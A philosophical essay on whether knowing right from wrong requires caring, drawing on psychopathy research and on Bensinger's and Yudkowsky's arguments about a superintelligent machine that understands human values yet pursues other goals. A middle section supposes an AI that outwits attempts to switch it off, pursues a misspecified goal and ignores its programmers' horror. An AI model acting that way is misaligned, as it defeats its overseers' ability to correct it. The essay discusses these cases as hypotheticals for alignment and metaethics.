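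In a 1995 study, the psychologist James Blair had psychopathic and non-psychopathic criminals in England read about various transgressions and judge whether each was permissible, how serious it was and whether its permissibility depended on authority. Only the non-psychopaths distinguished moral from conventional transgressions. The philosopher Zarpentine concludes that psychopaths treat moral rules as most of us treat etiquette. But Levy reports that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to say that *no* transgression would be acceptable, whoever allowed it, so they appear to have treated rules of etiquette as moral rules.

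Their answers may also have been insincere. An offender who hopes to seem reformed has a reason to condemn everything, even breaches of convention such as talking in class. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) therefore used a forced-choice version of the task with 109 imprisoned offenders who had varying degrees of psychopathy. The offenders had to say which transgressions were moral and which were conventional, so they could not do well by condemning all of them equally. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did.

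Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is not enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is weaker than saying that they do know. Levy thinks the forced choice made the task easier, and someone might succeed at it by remembering which kinds of act get people into serious trouble.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, drew a bolder conclusion from a different test. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and 14 involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. For each act, the men answered "yes" or "no" to "Would you do it?"

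All three groups said "yes" more often to the impersonal harms, and the groups did not differ statistically significantly on either kind of harm. In a separate stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which suggested that the psychopaths were emotionally unusual. Cima and colleagues inferred that normal emotional processing isn't necessary for judging such dilemmas, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

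There are several reasons to doubt this inference. The study had only 14 psychopaths, so one man's answer to a question changes the group's result by about 7 percentage points, and the study could easily miss a real difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person for the benefit of others, the psychopaths approved of the harm 20 to 40 percent more often than the other groups, but the answers varied too much for the difference to be reliable. *Rational, emotional, or both?* adds that different components of psychopathy are associated with moral decisions in opposite directions, so these associations could cancel out when researchers compare total scores.

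The wording is a more basic problem, because "Would you do it?" asks a man to predict his own behaviour. He might answer "yes" about an act he thinks is wrong, or "no" about one he thinks is permissible but disgusting. Cima and colleagues also asked everyone how important it is to keep promises, not to steal and so on, partly to check whether the psychopaths were lying. Again, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. But a man who wanted to mislead the researchers would know to say that stealing was bad.

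A dilemma of this kind may also be a poor test of whether moral knowledge requires caring or understanding. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles of moral reasoning and don't isolate judgments about distressing a victim. Someone can apply "save the greater number" to a trolley problem without any sense of what is bad about frightening a person.

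All of these tests do not easily distinguish a person's own moral judgments from predictions of other people's. A psychopath who answers "Hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it" may be reporting his own view or what he knows everyone thinks. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate the two. It asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

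In *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, Sinnott-Armstrong describes a test that doesn't rely on what people say. He and his collaborators tested whether words for moral wrongs, such as "murder", automatically triggered negative responses in prisoners. The responses came in under a second, too fast to control. Prisoners with low psychopathy scores responded negatively to the words, as expected. In those with high scores, the effect was much weaker or absent, although other unpleasant things still triggered a normal response. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that their moral talk is in effect in inverted commas.

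This is better evidence that psychopaths lack a common reaction to wrongdoing than that they lack moral beliefs. A judge who has presided over hundreds of murder trials might stop reacting to the word "murder" and still believe that murder is wrong. We can conclude that the prisoners don't make genuine moral judgments only if we assume that the reaction is part of the judgment, which externalists deny.

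Better studies would face the same difficulty. If psychopaths passed every test of moral judgment, an internalist could say that they had merely learned to apply the words. If they failed, an externalist could say that these particular people are ignorant of morality, which doesn't show that someone who knew all about it would have to care. Studies can show what psychopaths can do and what motivates them, but whether psychopaths believe that an act is wrong also depends on what such a belief is, which the two sides dispute.

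### The genie that knows but doesn't care

A related argument about AI risk also separates knowing from caring. In 2013, Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI, argued that a superintelligent machine might understand a wish perfectly and have no goal of granting it. In his example, someone asks a genie-like machine to fulfill their values, and it leaves them standing in a heap of ashes. His argument answers the objection that this could never happen because nobody built the machine to be cruel, and a machine that misunderstood the wish or was too weak to grant it would not be superintelligent.

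His argument depends on the difference between a machine's model of the world and its goals. A superintelligent machine would have an accurate model of what people value, because that helps it predict them. But the model doesn't determine what the machine pursues. The machine could work out that its programmers would be horrified by its plans and wish they had programmed it differently, and still carry on making paperclips.

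Bensinger argues that programmers who want a machine to adopt their values once it is intelligent enough to understand them would have to build that instruction into an early version of the machine, which he calls the seed. They would have to write the seed without the superintelligence's help, because it wouldn't exist yet. The seed might not be able to work out what "our values" means, so the programmers would have to give it some way of identifying them. If they made a mistake, the seed could grow into a machine that understood the mistake and had no reason to correct it.

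The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected to the way people describe such machines. Suppose a machine with the goal "make humans happy" decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure, while everyone protests that this would not make them happy. Loosemore said that a machine unable to see the contradiction would be too stupid to threaten anyone. The scenario requires a machine that understands people well enough to outwit them whenever they try to switch it off, but doesn't grasp that people get some say in what counts as their happiness. He thought that anyone who believes a machine could be so brilliant in one area and so incoherent in another has to explain how.

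Bensinger's machine knows that the drip is not what people meant by "happy". It uses the drip because its actual goal is something else, perhaps a certain level of brain activity that its programmers mistook for happiness. Similarly, a tenant who keeps a dog despite a "no pets" rule may know exactly what the landlord meant. Loosemore is right that the combination of abilities he describes would be odd, but Bensinger's machine doesn't have it.

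Loosemore's objection holds for a machine whose actual goal is to do what people mean, because such a machine would not choose the drip if it understood people well. The practical question is how to give a machine that goal, and the machine's understanding may be more useful for this than Bensinger suggested. A later contributor to the discussion pointed to Constitutional AI, in which developers train a language model partly on its own assessments of whether its answers follow written principles. This uses the model's grasp of the principles to shape its behaviour. But the developers have to set up the training, so the example doesn't show that understanding people's values leads a machine to adopt them.

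Bensinger's argument requires only that the genie know what we value, not what is right. If a slaveholder made the wish, the genie could know that he values owning people without having any belief about whether slavery is wrong. An internalist can therefore accept everything Bensinger says about the genie. Internalism implies that a genie that judged its own act to be wrong would have some motivation to stop, at least if it was rational. It doesn't imply that a genie would have any such motivation merely because it believed that humans would hate the ashes.

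This also means that we can't use the genie as an example of an amoralist, an agent that knows it is acting wrongly and doesn't care. The genie may have no moral beliefs of its own, just as a historian can describe the values of ancient Rome without sharing them. We would have to add the belief that it is acting wrongly, and internalists would then dispute that it could hold this belief without being motivated by it.

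### Knowing that an act is wrong and grasping why

The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. Suppose Priya's aunt, who has excellent judgment, tells Priya that it would be wrong to publish her late grandfather's letters. The aunt is right and Priya believes her, so Priya seems to know that it would be wrong. But because she doesn't understand why, she can't tell whether she may show one of the letters to a historian, or publish the letters of a stranger who died 300 years ago.

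The reason is that her grandfather wrote about the secrets of people who are still alive. If Priya understood this, she could work out that letters about the weather would be harmless, and that it matters whether the historian can keep a secret. Moral understanding in this sense includes both a belief about one case and the ability to handle new ones. Tests of moral competence in AI models measure something similar when they change the relevant facts and check whether the model's verdict changes.

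People often find it odd to rely entirely on someone else's word about morality. Nobody would mind if Priya learned a train time from her aunt. But if Priya gave up meat and could say only that her aunt had told her it was wrong, many people would think something was missing. Priya might know that eating meat is wrong but not understand what makes it wrong. This distinction between knowledge and understanding explains the reaction better than the claim that nobody can get moral knowledge from someone else's word. That claim seems too strong, since children learn that it is wrong to pull the cat's tail before they can say much about animal pain.

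Another philosopher, Paulina Sliwa, denies that moral understanding is anything more than moral knowledge. On a view like hers, Priya only needs to know that publishing the letters would be wrong *because* it would expose people who had confided in her grandfather. Her aunt could tell her this too, but Priya might then repeat the explanation and still be unsure about the historian. So someone who holds this view has to count the ability to recognize the same reason in other cases as part of knowing right from wrong.

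People also have good reasons to take moral advice. A manager deciding whether to sack a friend may ask a colleague whether she is being fair, because she knows the friendship could distort her judgment. If the colleague is more impartial, she may be more likely to get the right answer by trusting him than by relying on her own judgment. She might still want to hear his reasons, so that she can check them and explain the decision to her friend.

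If a predictor has moral beliefs at all, it may have got them by forecasting what people will say and assuming that they are usually right. Like Priya, it would then be relying on a kind of testimony, although people may never actually give it. But it isn't stuck, as she is, when it meets a new case. It can forecast what her aunt would say about the historian, the stranger's letters and ten thousand other cases, as well as her aunt's reasons.

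If the aunt's reasons are good, the maximizer could correctly explain that draining the reservoir is wrong because it leaves people thirsty. On a view like Sliwa's, it is hard to say what else the maximizer would need. Someone who thinks understanding is a separate achievement might say that the maximizer has to get directly from the thirst to the wrongness. Instead it relies on a forecast, like the man who uses a rule book to work out what a painting shows.

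The philosopher Iris Murdoch, Denham's main subject, would require even more, because she held that people need a loving attention to others even to discern what morality requires. The maximizer lacks this attention, but it could draw on that of other people by predicting what a compassionate person would notice about a thirsty family. At most, Murdoch's view implies that somebody has to be compassionate for the forecasts to be useful as a guide to morality.

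The difference between these two routes matters when people's judgment changes for the worse. Suppose something in the town's water makes everyone, including the aunt, stop minding whether their neighbours go thirsty. Someone who grasps why the draining is wrong has no reason to change her mind, since the neighbours are just as thirsty as before. The maximizer forecasts that people will now approve, and if it relies on the latest forecasts, it will conclude that the draining has become permissible.

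The predictor could ignore verdicts that people reach under the influence of the water. But it needs some moral judgment to choose which influences to ignore, just as a predictor of idealized approval does. If it can see that thirst counts against an act whatever people say, it has some moral judgment of its own and no longer depends entirely on forecasts. Otherwise, it will repeat people's mistakes, like the perfect predictor in the slaveholding town.

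## Yudkowsky's account of morality as one fixed standard

If something in the water made people stop caring whether their neighbours went thirsty, most of us would say that draining the reservoir was still wrong. Yudkowsky (2008) offers an explanation in *The Meaning of Right*. He thinks "right" stands for one particular standard, which covers whether people survive, are happy, and control their own lives, and much more. Approval isn't part of the standard, so a change in what people approve of doesn't change which acts meet it.

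Yudkowsky's account is the best-known source of the idea that "morality" refers to human values and not to whatever a paperclip maximizer pursues. He presented it at the end of a long series of blog posts. He says he needed a theory of what "right" means because he wanted to build a machine that would do what is right.

### Rightness as something we calculate

Yudkowsky begins with how the rightness of an outcome carries over to the acts that bring it about. Suppose a child is strapped to a railway track and a switch would stop the train. If it is right to flip the switch, it is right to pull a string that flips it, and right to press a button that pulls the string. When Yudkowsky was younger, he was willing to doubt that human life had any value, but he never thought to doubt that if we should save the child, we should press the button.

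A simple machine could plan in the same way. It searches forwards from the actions it can take and backwards from outcomes in which the child lives, and it labels every step that leads to one of those outcomes. When the two searches meet, the machine has a plan and carries it out. Its programmers could name the label "should", but the label would only mean "leads to the child living".

The label isn't a physical ingredient of the actions. Yudkowsky compares it to the remainder when we divide a number by five. A group of 17 pebbles has a remainder of 2, and anyone who says 3 is mistaken, even though no instrument could detect the remainder as it might detect an electric charge. If our brains had shown us remainders automatically before we learned to count, we might have wrongly supposed that they were something extra inside the pebbles, but we could still have been right about which groups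 had which remainder.

In his view, people label acts as right by a much longer calculation than the machine's. He thinks "should" stands for an enormous list of questions about survival, happiness, freedom, justice and many other things. We use this list all the time but can't inspect it or write it out, just as we use our neurons without being able to list them.

### A function with one argument

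A function takes one or more inputs, which mathematicians call arguments, and returns an output. Yudkowsky's example is the word "sexy". We can treat it as a function of two arguments, an admirer and the person admired, and then the answer depends on whose taste we put in. Or we can settle on one admirer's taste and treat "sexy" as a function of one argument, the person admired. The two corresponding versions of "right" are:

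- right(judge, situation)
- right(situation)

In the two-argument version, we look up the judge's values and apply them to the situation. Yudkowsky thinks that "right" is the one-argument version, in which the values are already part of the function and the situation is the only input.

Suppose someone slips Maya a pill that makes her want to kill people. If "right" were a function of two arguments, an act and the person judging it, killing would be wrong as judged by Maya before the pill and right as judged by her afterward. On Yudkowsky's account, killing is wrong both before and after she takes the pill, because the function depends on whether anyone died, not on what Maya wants. If she then kills someone, something other than morality is controlling her actions.

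The same is true of fairness. Yudkowsky says that if three people find a pie and one of them insists on having it all, a fair division is still a third each, because what is fair doesn't depend on what the people present think is fair.

Yudkowsky's function includes both what people value now and the moral arguments that would move us if we heard them. If it included only present values, a slaveholder could not be mistaken about slavery. Our present values therefore approximate what we would conclude after hearing all these arguments, insofar as there is a single conclusion.

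*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes several ways someone can be wrong about what their own morality implies. For example, Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. He may be confused about consciousness, and so hold a view of personhood that he would give up if he understood consciousness better. Or his religious upbringing may be affecting his judgment, even though he has decided that it shouldn't.

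Computer science offers a more extreme example of how a person can have a rule and not know what follows from it. One Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer, has only six internal states and two symbols, yet it writes about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops. Someone could memorize its instructions in a few minutes and have no idea what it would write.

Maya's opinions can therefore change without the standard changing, but not every influence on them is acceptable. In the discussion of *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky accepts learning a new fact as an influence on her morality but rejects a drug. One reader there imagined that somebody had reprogrammed everyone to enjoy murder. When another said he wouldn't take a murder-lover's moral arguments seriously, the first replied that someone born in 1800 might have dismissed the arguments against slavery in the same way. Under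 Yudkowsky's distinction, a man from 1800 who was persuaded by the abolitionists would be following his own standard to a new conclusion, while the people reprogrammed to enjoy murder would have lost their original standard.

### Pebble-sorters and paperclips

The paperclip maximizer also plans by working backwards from outcomes, but it looks for acts that lead to paperclips. On Yudkowsky's account, it doesn't hold the view that making paperclips is right. That would be an answer to the question of what is right, and the maximizer is guided by a different question. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* makes the same point about a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer, which do different things without disagreeing about anything. (Philosophers who use Moral Twin Earth cases dispute this use of "disagree".)

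We find it hard to see our own values as one standard among many possible ones, so Yudkowsky wrote a parable about creatures with a stranger standard. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes a species that cares above all about making correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct. Early in their history they built heaps of 23 and 29. A leader called Biko then declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more of that size, until educated members of the species gradually came to reject such heaps.

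Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1,957 pebbles were correct. The war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, and even the side that had favoured heaps of 1,957 reluctantly gave them up.

The parable never states the rule, but many readers work it out. A heap is correct if it contains a prime number of pebbles, meaning a number divisible only by itself and 1. Biko's heap was incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher's argument worked because 1,957 is 19 × 103.

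The pebble-sorters are about to build artificial intelligence. The Heap Relativists warn that the machines might decide to build heaps of 8, and add that the machines would be no more right or wrong than the pebble-sorters. Most of the others find this absurd, because they think any mind clever enough to be dangerous would immediately see that 8 is incorrect. They believe that if Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would have noticed the mistake as it grew more intelligent and changed its goal to favour 101 or 103.

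The majority is probably right that the machine would recognize which heaps are correct, but wrong to expect that it would therefore make only those heaps. A reader of the parable can check that 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and can judge large heaps better than the pebble-sorters do, but has no wish to scatter heaps of 8. A very intelligent machine with the goal of making heaps of 91 could be in the same position. It would know that 91 isn't prime and keep making them. We would make the pebble-sorters' mistake if we expected a paperclip maximizer to stop once it understood that it was harming people.

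If the pebble-sorters' word "correct" refers to primeness, as Yudkowsky's account suggests, the Heap Relativists are wrong too. They are right that a machine might prefer heaps of 8, but those heaps would still be incorrect because 8 isn't prime, and a pill that made every pebble-sorter love the number 8 wouldn't change that.

One commenter instead thought the parable implied that the relativists were right, because there is obviously no right way to sort pebbles. The pebble-sorters' project looks arbitrary to outsiders, however exact their standard is. Most objections to Yudkowsky's account start from the idea that human morality might look just as arbitrary to someone who didn't share it.

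### How human values could fix what "right" refers to

The standard that "right" refers to comes from human minds but doesn't mention them, which may seem odd. An example from Kripke helps explain this. Scientists once defined the metre as the length of a metal bar near Paris. Kripke argued that the bar fixed *which* length "metre" refers to, but that "one metre" doesn't mean "whatever length the bar has". If somebody had heated the bar, it would have been slightly longer than a metre.

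We can read Yudkowsky as saying that human values fix the reference of "right" in a similar way. They are the reason that the word picks out this standard rather than another, but they aren't part of what it means. Two claims are then both true:

- If people had valued cruelty, cruelty would still have been wrong.
- If people had valued cruelty, they might have used the word "wrong" for something else.

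In the first claim, we use our own word to describe their situation, as with Putnam's lakes of XYZ, while the second is about how they would have used the word. Someone who confuses the two will think Yudkowsky is saying that cruelty would be right if we liked it.

### Ord's summary

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's theory as the claim that "I should X" means "I would attempt to X were I fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected this summary and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to explain why. In his view, "I should X" means that X answers the long, fixed question behind the word "should", and what I would attempt isn't part of that question.

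The difference matters for the pill. If the pill gives Maya a basic desire to kill that no information would remove, then after taking it she would attempt to kill even when fully informed. On Ord's summary, she would then be speaking truly if she said "I should kill". Ord could avoid this by referring to what Maya would attempt as she actually is *now*. His summary would then agree with Yudkowsky's account about the pill, but it would still explain the wrongness of killing by what Maya would or wouldn't attempt, whereas Yudkowsky's account explains it by the fact that people die.

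What people would attempt can also differ from what they should do. A smoker who knew everything about lung cancer might still light a cigarette. We could say that she isn't fully informed, or that her craving doesn't count, but then we would be adjusting the summary to fit what we already think she should do.

Ord asked Yudkowsky to specify the fixed question. He imagined a woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments, and asked whether her question is how to maximize her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that her question starts from her present aim together with her openness to the arguments, and that the ordinary word "should" refers to what the arguments would lead her to value. In this case, his answer agrees with Ord's summary.

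Ord also asked whether two good changes in a person's values can add up to a bad one. In his example, Mary at 20 would approve of the values she will have at 40, and at 40 she would approve of those she will have at 60, but at 20 she would be horrified by the values she will have at 60. Yudkowsky called this progress and remarked that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of our civilization.

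This reply makes the standard less fixed than it first seemed. Only the starting point and the acceptable ways of moving on from it stay fixed, and people may use them to reach a view that the starting point condemns. Admirers of filial piety who came to praise a man for cutting off his own flesh could also have approved of each step. To call Mary's case progress and theirs a mistake, we would have to show that some step in theirs wasn't a response to a good argument. Yudkowsky admits that words like "relevant" already assume a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable influences, and he says that the choice of how to extrapolate people's values is itself open to moral criticism.

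### His answer to the open question

Moore's test is to ask whether something that fits a proposed definition of "good" is really good. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky answers by comparing two kinds of question. If we ask why some event was right, we may learn a new fact, such as that the child on the track survived, or we may need a complicated argument to see what follows from facts we already know. But if we ask why happiness is good and replace "good" with what it stands for, we are asking why happiness belongs on a list that begins with happiness. He compares this to asking why 4 = 4, rather than why 2 + 2 = 4.

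He gives a similar answer to someone who asks why the function as a whole is right. "Right" and "the function that labels things right in your brain" are two ways of referring to the same thing, like "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus". If we could write out in full what each stands for, the question would become whether A is A. The question seems open because nobody can write them out.

This explains well why short definitions fail. Any rule a philosopher can state will leave out most of the function, so it makes sense to doubt it. Yudkowsky adds that we can always imagine some other value overriding the one we are looking at. In his example, saving the child wouldn't be right if it somehow made everyone on Earth unable to love. He thinks there is only the whole collection of values, though people may conclude that there must be one perfect criterion behind them all.

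It is less clear that having the whole list would close the question. Suppose a printout of the list, with every argument that would move us, permitted something we now find monstrous. Yudkowsky could say that we would judge the printout with the same function, so if we were still horrified after hearing all the arguments, the printout must contain an error. But someone might accept that the printout was accurate and still wonder whether human beings had been wrong all along. On his account this doubt makes no sense, though it seems to many people to make sense.

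### Whether this is relativism

Allan Crossman, another commenter, called Yudkowsky a moral relativist, since relativists hold that no universal standard exists for judging moral claims. Crossman accepted that it is an objective matter whether an act satisfies a particular set of concerns. But he saw no objective way to show that one set is more correct than another, except by the standards of the sets themselves. Ord agreed.

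The argument continued under a 2010 LessWrong post, *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*. The post says that a theory like Yudkowsky's works in practice like denying that moral facts exist. If aliens had a different list of values, we would have no reason to expect them to discover ours, and they wouldn't change theirs after learning where ours came from.

A critic said that if someone asks why we should do what we prefer rather than what aliens prefer, the honest answer is "because that's what we prefer". Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't a relativist and that moral statements can be true or false. His own answer to the question was that children should live and be happy. He argued that this answer doesn't mention humans and isn't a fact about them, although they find it compelling.

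Yudkowsky separates the cause of an act from its justification. If a woman pulls a child off the track, the structure of her brain is part of the cause but not part of the justification, which is that the child lives. He says a relativist would have to accept that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them, whereas his own account implies that it would still be wrong.

The critic granted all this, including that "right" is a rigid designator, but still thought the charge was fair, because Yudkowsky could have called countless other functions "right" and chose this one by looking at human brains. Another commenter thought the dispute was largely about definitions. Yudkowsky is a relativist if that means thinking that no standard is correct except as judged by some standard, but not if it means thinking that an act becomes right when we come to approve of it.

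Another problem, whichever definition we use, is that while Bob can be wrong about abortion, he can't be wrong in his most basic values. Those values, together with the arguments he would accept, determine what he is talking about. The young Yudkowsky took seriously the idea that all our moral beliefs might be as mistaken as the belief in slavery. He later thought he should have asked himself how, if he knew nothing about morality, he could be so sure that it didn't consist of doing whatever Emperor Ming says. By rejecting that rule, he showed that he already knew something about what is right.

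This is a good reply to someone who claims to know nothing about morality, but it is weaker as a defence of our basic values. Scientists also have to use their current methods to look for faults in those methods, yet we accept that the methods could have faults they would never find.

### Whether the maximizer could say the same

Suppose the maximizer has a word, "clight", for whatever leads to paperclips. It could then hold a theory almost identical to Yudkowsky's. What is clight would depend only on the situation. If someone reprogrammed the maximizer to love children, melting down paperclips to make toys would still not be clight. The resident who wants to keep the reservoir full is only pursuing what is right, so she has no rival view of what is clight. If the two theories match this closely, "right" may have a special status only because we are the ones speaking.

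A reader of *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* raised a version of this worry. He thought his own values were the best he had found, but he would have believed the same of any other values he held. Yudkowsky answered that with different values, the reader would have believed, correctly, that they were "frooter" than any others, which is a different belief from thinking them better. In the same way, the maximizer believes that paperclips are more clight than children, not that they are better, and the resident can agree that they are more clight.

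The reader accepted this, but called it a matter of phrasing. The reply shows that the maximizer and the resident aren't making the same claim about different things, but not that being better is special compared with being frooter, apart from our caring about it. Clarke-Doane's argument about "ought" and "ought-twin" raises the same difficulty, since someone who knew what was right and what was clight could seemingly still ask which to follow.

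Yudkowsky would ask what the critic means by "special". Saving children is better than making paperclips by the standard of what is right, and worse by the standard of what is clight. He sees no neutral third standard we could use to choose between these two, and he doesn't think we should want one.

He also compares morality with reasoning. We can't argue a rock into accepting logic, and when we ask whether to trust our brains, we have to use our brains to answer. Most people don't conclude from this that logic is merely our preference. But the comparison is imperfect. An agent that refuses to learn from experience will keep making false predictions and will probably fail at whatever it is trying to do, while the maximizer ignores morality and still makes accurate predictions and many paperclips.

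### Whether the standard has authority

Suppose a woman sees three men holding an old man's head under water for fun, and shouts at them to stop. She seems to be making a demand that they must obey whether or not they care about the old man, not just telling them what she wants or advising them on how to get what they want. Thomas Hobbes distinguished command from counsel, and the philosopher Stephen Darwall has argued that moral demands presuppose the authority to make them. Critics doubt that the woman would have this authority under a theory like Yudkowsky's.

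Yudkowsky's account gives the woman only part of what she needs. On his account, what the men are doing is wrong, and it would be wrong even if they enjoyed it, had thought it over carefully and could never be persuaded otherwise. But it doesn't follow that they have any reason to stop. If the maximizer were drowning the old man to protect its factory, she would have one standard and the maximizer another, and nothing outside the two would make hers the better one. To an outside observer, she would be trying to impose her will on the maximizer, much as a pencil maximizer might.

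One answer is that no theory does much better. Yudkowsky imagines a great light in the sky that tells us pain is better than happiness and orders us to kill babies. We would still have to decide whether to obey, and he thinks we would have no moral reason to. If a less sinister light announced that everyone ought to maximize pleasure, the woman could inform the men that they were failing to do this, but it isn't obvious why a fact about the correct values would entitle her to give them orders. Even if values are written into the universe, someone who thinks morality has authority needs to explain where that authority comes from.

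The woman's demand may rest on rules that agents with very different aims all have reason to accept. Even agents that care about nothing in common can usually get more of what they want if they don't attack one another. When she shouts "stop", she could be speaking for such a rule as well as for the old man, and her demand would then have a basis that doesn't depend on the men sharing her values. But a maximizer powerful enough to have nothing to fear from anyone might have no reason to accept the rule. The rule also doesn't seem to explain her anger, which is about what is happening to the old man rather than the breach of a mutually useful rule.

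The objection is therefore strongest for people who think an act is wrong only if everyone has reason to avoid it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his account can't meet this requirement. He hopes for much agreement among humans, whose brains are similar, but he thinks there are too many possible minds for any moral argument to persuade them all.

### What a predictor could do with the function

If Yudkowsky is right, someone who studied human beings well enough could learn more than what people will say. A perfect predictor of Biko's followers would expect them to call a heap of 91 correct, but someone who had worked out that "correct" referred to primeness would know that they were mistaken. In the slaveholding town, an agent that calculated the function behind the word "wrong" could avoid the town's 40 mistakes, provided they are mistakes by the standard that the townspeople's own word refers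 to.

The original argument from prediction needed an extra premise connecting what people approve of with what is right. On Yudkowsky's account, this connection is a fact about what people's words refer to, so the maximizer could in principle discover it by studying people. It would also have to work out which influences on people's minds count as arguments, which Yudkowsky says is also part of the function. The maximizer could learn people's standards for arguments in the same way where those standards are consistent, but there may be no single answer to find where the outcome depends on which argument people hear first.

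The maximizer could then calculate that draining the reservoir is wrong, as reliably as we can calculate that 1,957 isn't prime. But it would still choose its plans by how many paperclips they produce, and would treat the wrongness of the draining as one more fact about the world, like the depth of the water.

An internalist could still deny that this counts as judging the draining wrong. Yudkowsky's theory is about what "wrong" refers to, and it is compatible with either view.

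## Whether the values are the speaker's, the culture's or the species'

Yudkowsky's function has "our" values built into it, but "our" could refer to several groups. Elin lives in a fishing town where custom requires a widow to give her house to her husband's brother. When this happens to a neighbour, Elin says, "It's wrong to make her leave." Nearly everyone else in the town approves of the custom, but most people elsewhere would condemn it.

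If "wrong" refers to what Elin's values forbid, her sentence is true, and a predictor can find this out by studying Elin. If it refers to what the town's values forbid, her sentence is false, and the predictor has to study the town. If it refers to what human values forbid, her sentence is probably true, but the predictor has to study humanity to find out. The predictor could forecast how everyone would judge the custom and still not know whether her sentence is true, because it might not know whose values "wrong" refers to.

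### The speaker's values

James Dreier argued in *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990) that what moral words mean depends on the speaker's values. His reason was motivational internalism, the view that accepting a moral judgment logically requires having some motivation. If that view is right, a theory of moral judgment should explain why, and speaker relativism offers a simple explanation. If "wrong", when Elin uses it, means in part the kinds of act she disapproves of, we should expect her to be against whatever she judges to be wrong.

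Dreier (2009), in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*, compares moral words on this view to "I" and "yesterday". The word "I" follows the same rule whoever says it, but "I live in New York" is about a different person for each speaker. Similarly, what "wrong" applies to depends on the speaker's moral system, which determines which acts count as wrong in every possible situation.

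"It rained yesterday", said on a Tuesday, states the same fact as "It rained on Monday". The rain itself has no special feature that makes it yesterday's. Dreier thinks the speaker relativist should treat moral facts the same way. In his example, Alastair is a committed utilitarian, and would still be one after full reflection. When Alastair says that it is sometimes permissible to imprison an innocent person, he attributes an ordinary property to the imprisonment, that of being among the available acts that produce the most happiness. Only the way he thinks of this property is moral, not the property itself.

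On this view, the paperclip maximizer could work out that Alastair's sentence was true, just as someone in Paris can work out that "I live in New York" is true when a New Yorker says it. It wouldn't be missing any further moral fact. But if it said Alastair's sentence itself, the meaning would change, as it would if the Parisian said "I live in New York".

Elin can still make mistakes if "wrong" refers to what she *would* disapprove of under ideal conditions, a version Dreier allows. The predictor would then have to forecast her approval under those conditions and could ignore her neighbours' approval, except where it would influence hers.

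Internalism gives speaker relativism only limited support. Externalists reject internalism, and internalists can explain the link between moral judgment and motivation in other ways. As Dreier himself points out, expressivism explains it well, because it holds that a sincere moral judgment expresses a motivating state, such as a plan. Speaker relativism also faces Moore's objection that it seems to imply that Elin and the brother-in-law who wants the house don't contradict each other.

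### Harman's visitors from space

Gilbert Harman tied moral judgments to agreements between people. In his 1975 article "Moral Relativism Defended", published in Spanish as *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (Harman 2015), he argued that morality arises when a group reaches an implicit agreement about how its members relate to one another. The members need not have discussed it, as long as each intends to keep to certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well.

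Harman compares "wrong" with "large". A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it makes no sense to ask whether the dog is simply large. He thinks it also makes no sense to ask, without reference to any agreement, whether it is wrong of someone to do something.

Harman applies his relativism only to what he calls inner judgments, which are judgments that someone ought to do something or that it was right or wrong *of them* to do it. Calling a person evil or an institution unjust is not an inner judgment, so his relativism does not cover it.

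Harman's main example is intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and have no concern for human life or happiness. The fact that something would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. He thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would resist them and judge them to be terrible enemies whom we should repel or even destroy.

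Harman says the same about a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the "family" and despising everyone else. The employee's job is to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt, and he would laugh if we argued that he ought not to. We could call him a criminal and send the police after him, but Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say it would be wrong of him to kill Ortcutt.

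Harman's explanation is that an inner judgment implies that the person has reasons to act, and that the speaker endorses those reasons. He assumes that reasons come from a person's own goals, desires and intentions, and the visitors have none that count in our favour. He therefore treats the moral "ought" as a relation between four things:

Ought(A, D, C, M)

This means roughly that, if agent A has motivating attitudes M, then given considerations C, act D is the one that the best reasons support. The considerations matter because someone may be obliged to attend a board meeting, given that he promised to, but obliged to go to a funeral instead, given that he is the dead person's only living relative. Any moral theory can accept this. Harman's theory is relativist because of the attitudes, which he thinks are intentions to keep to an agreement that the speaker, the agent and the audience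 normally share.

Many people will feel that what the visitors do is wrong, whatever the visitors care about. Harman can accept part of this, because he distinguishes between saying that an act is wrong and saying that it is wrong of someone to do it. He is willing to say that what Hitler did was wrong. But "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak to him, because it seems Hitler could not have been moved by the moral considerations behind the judgment.

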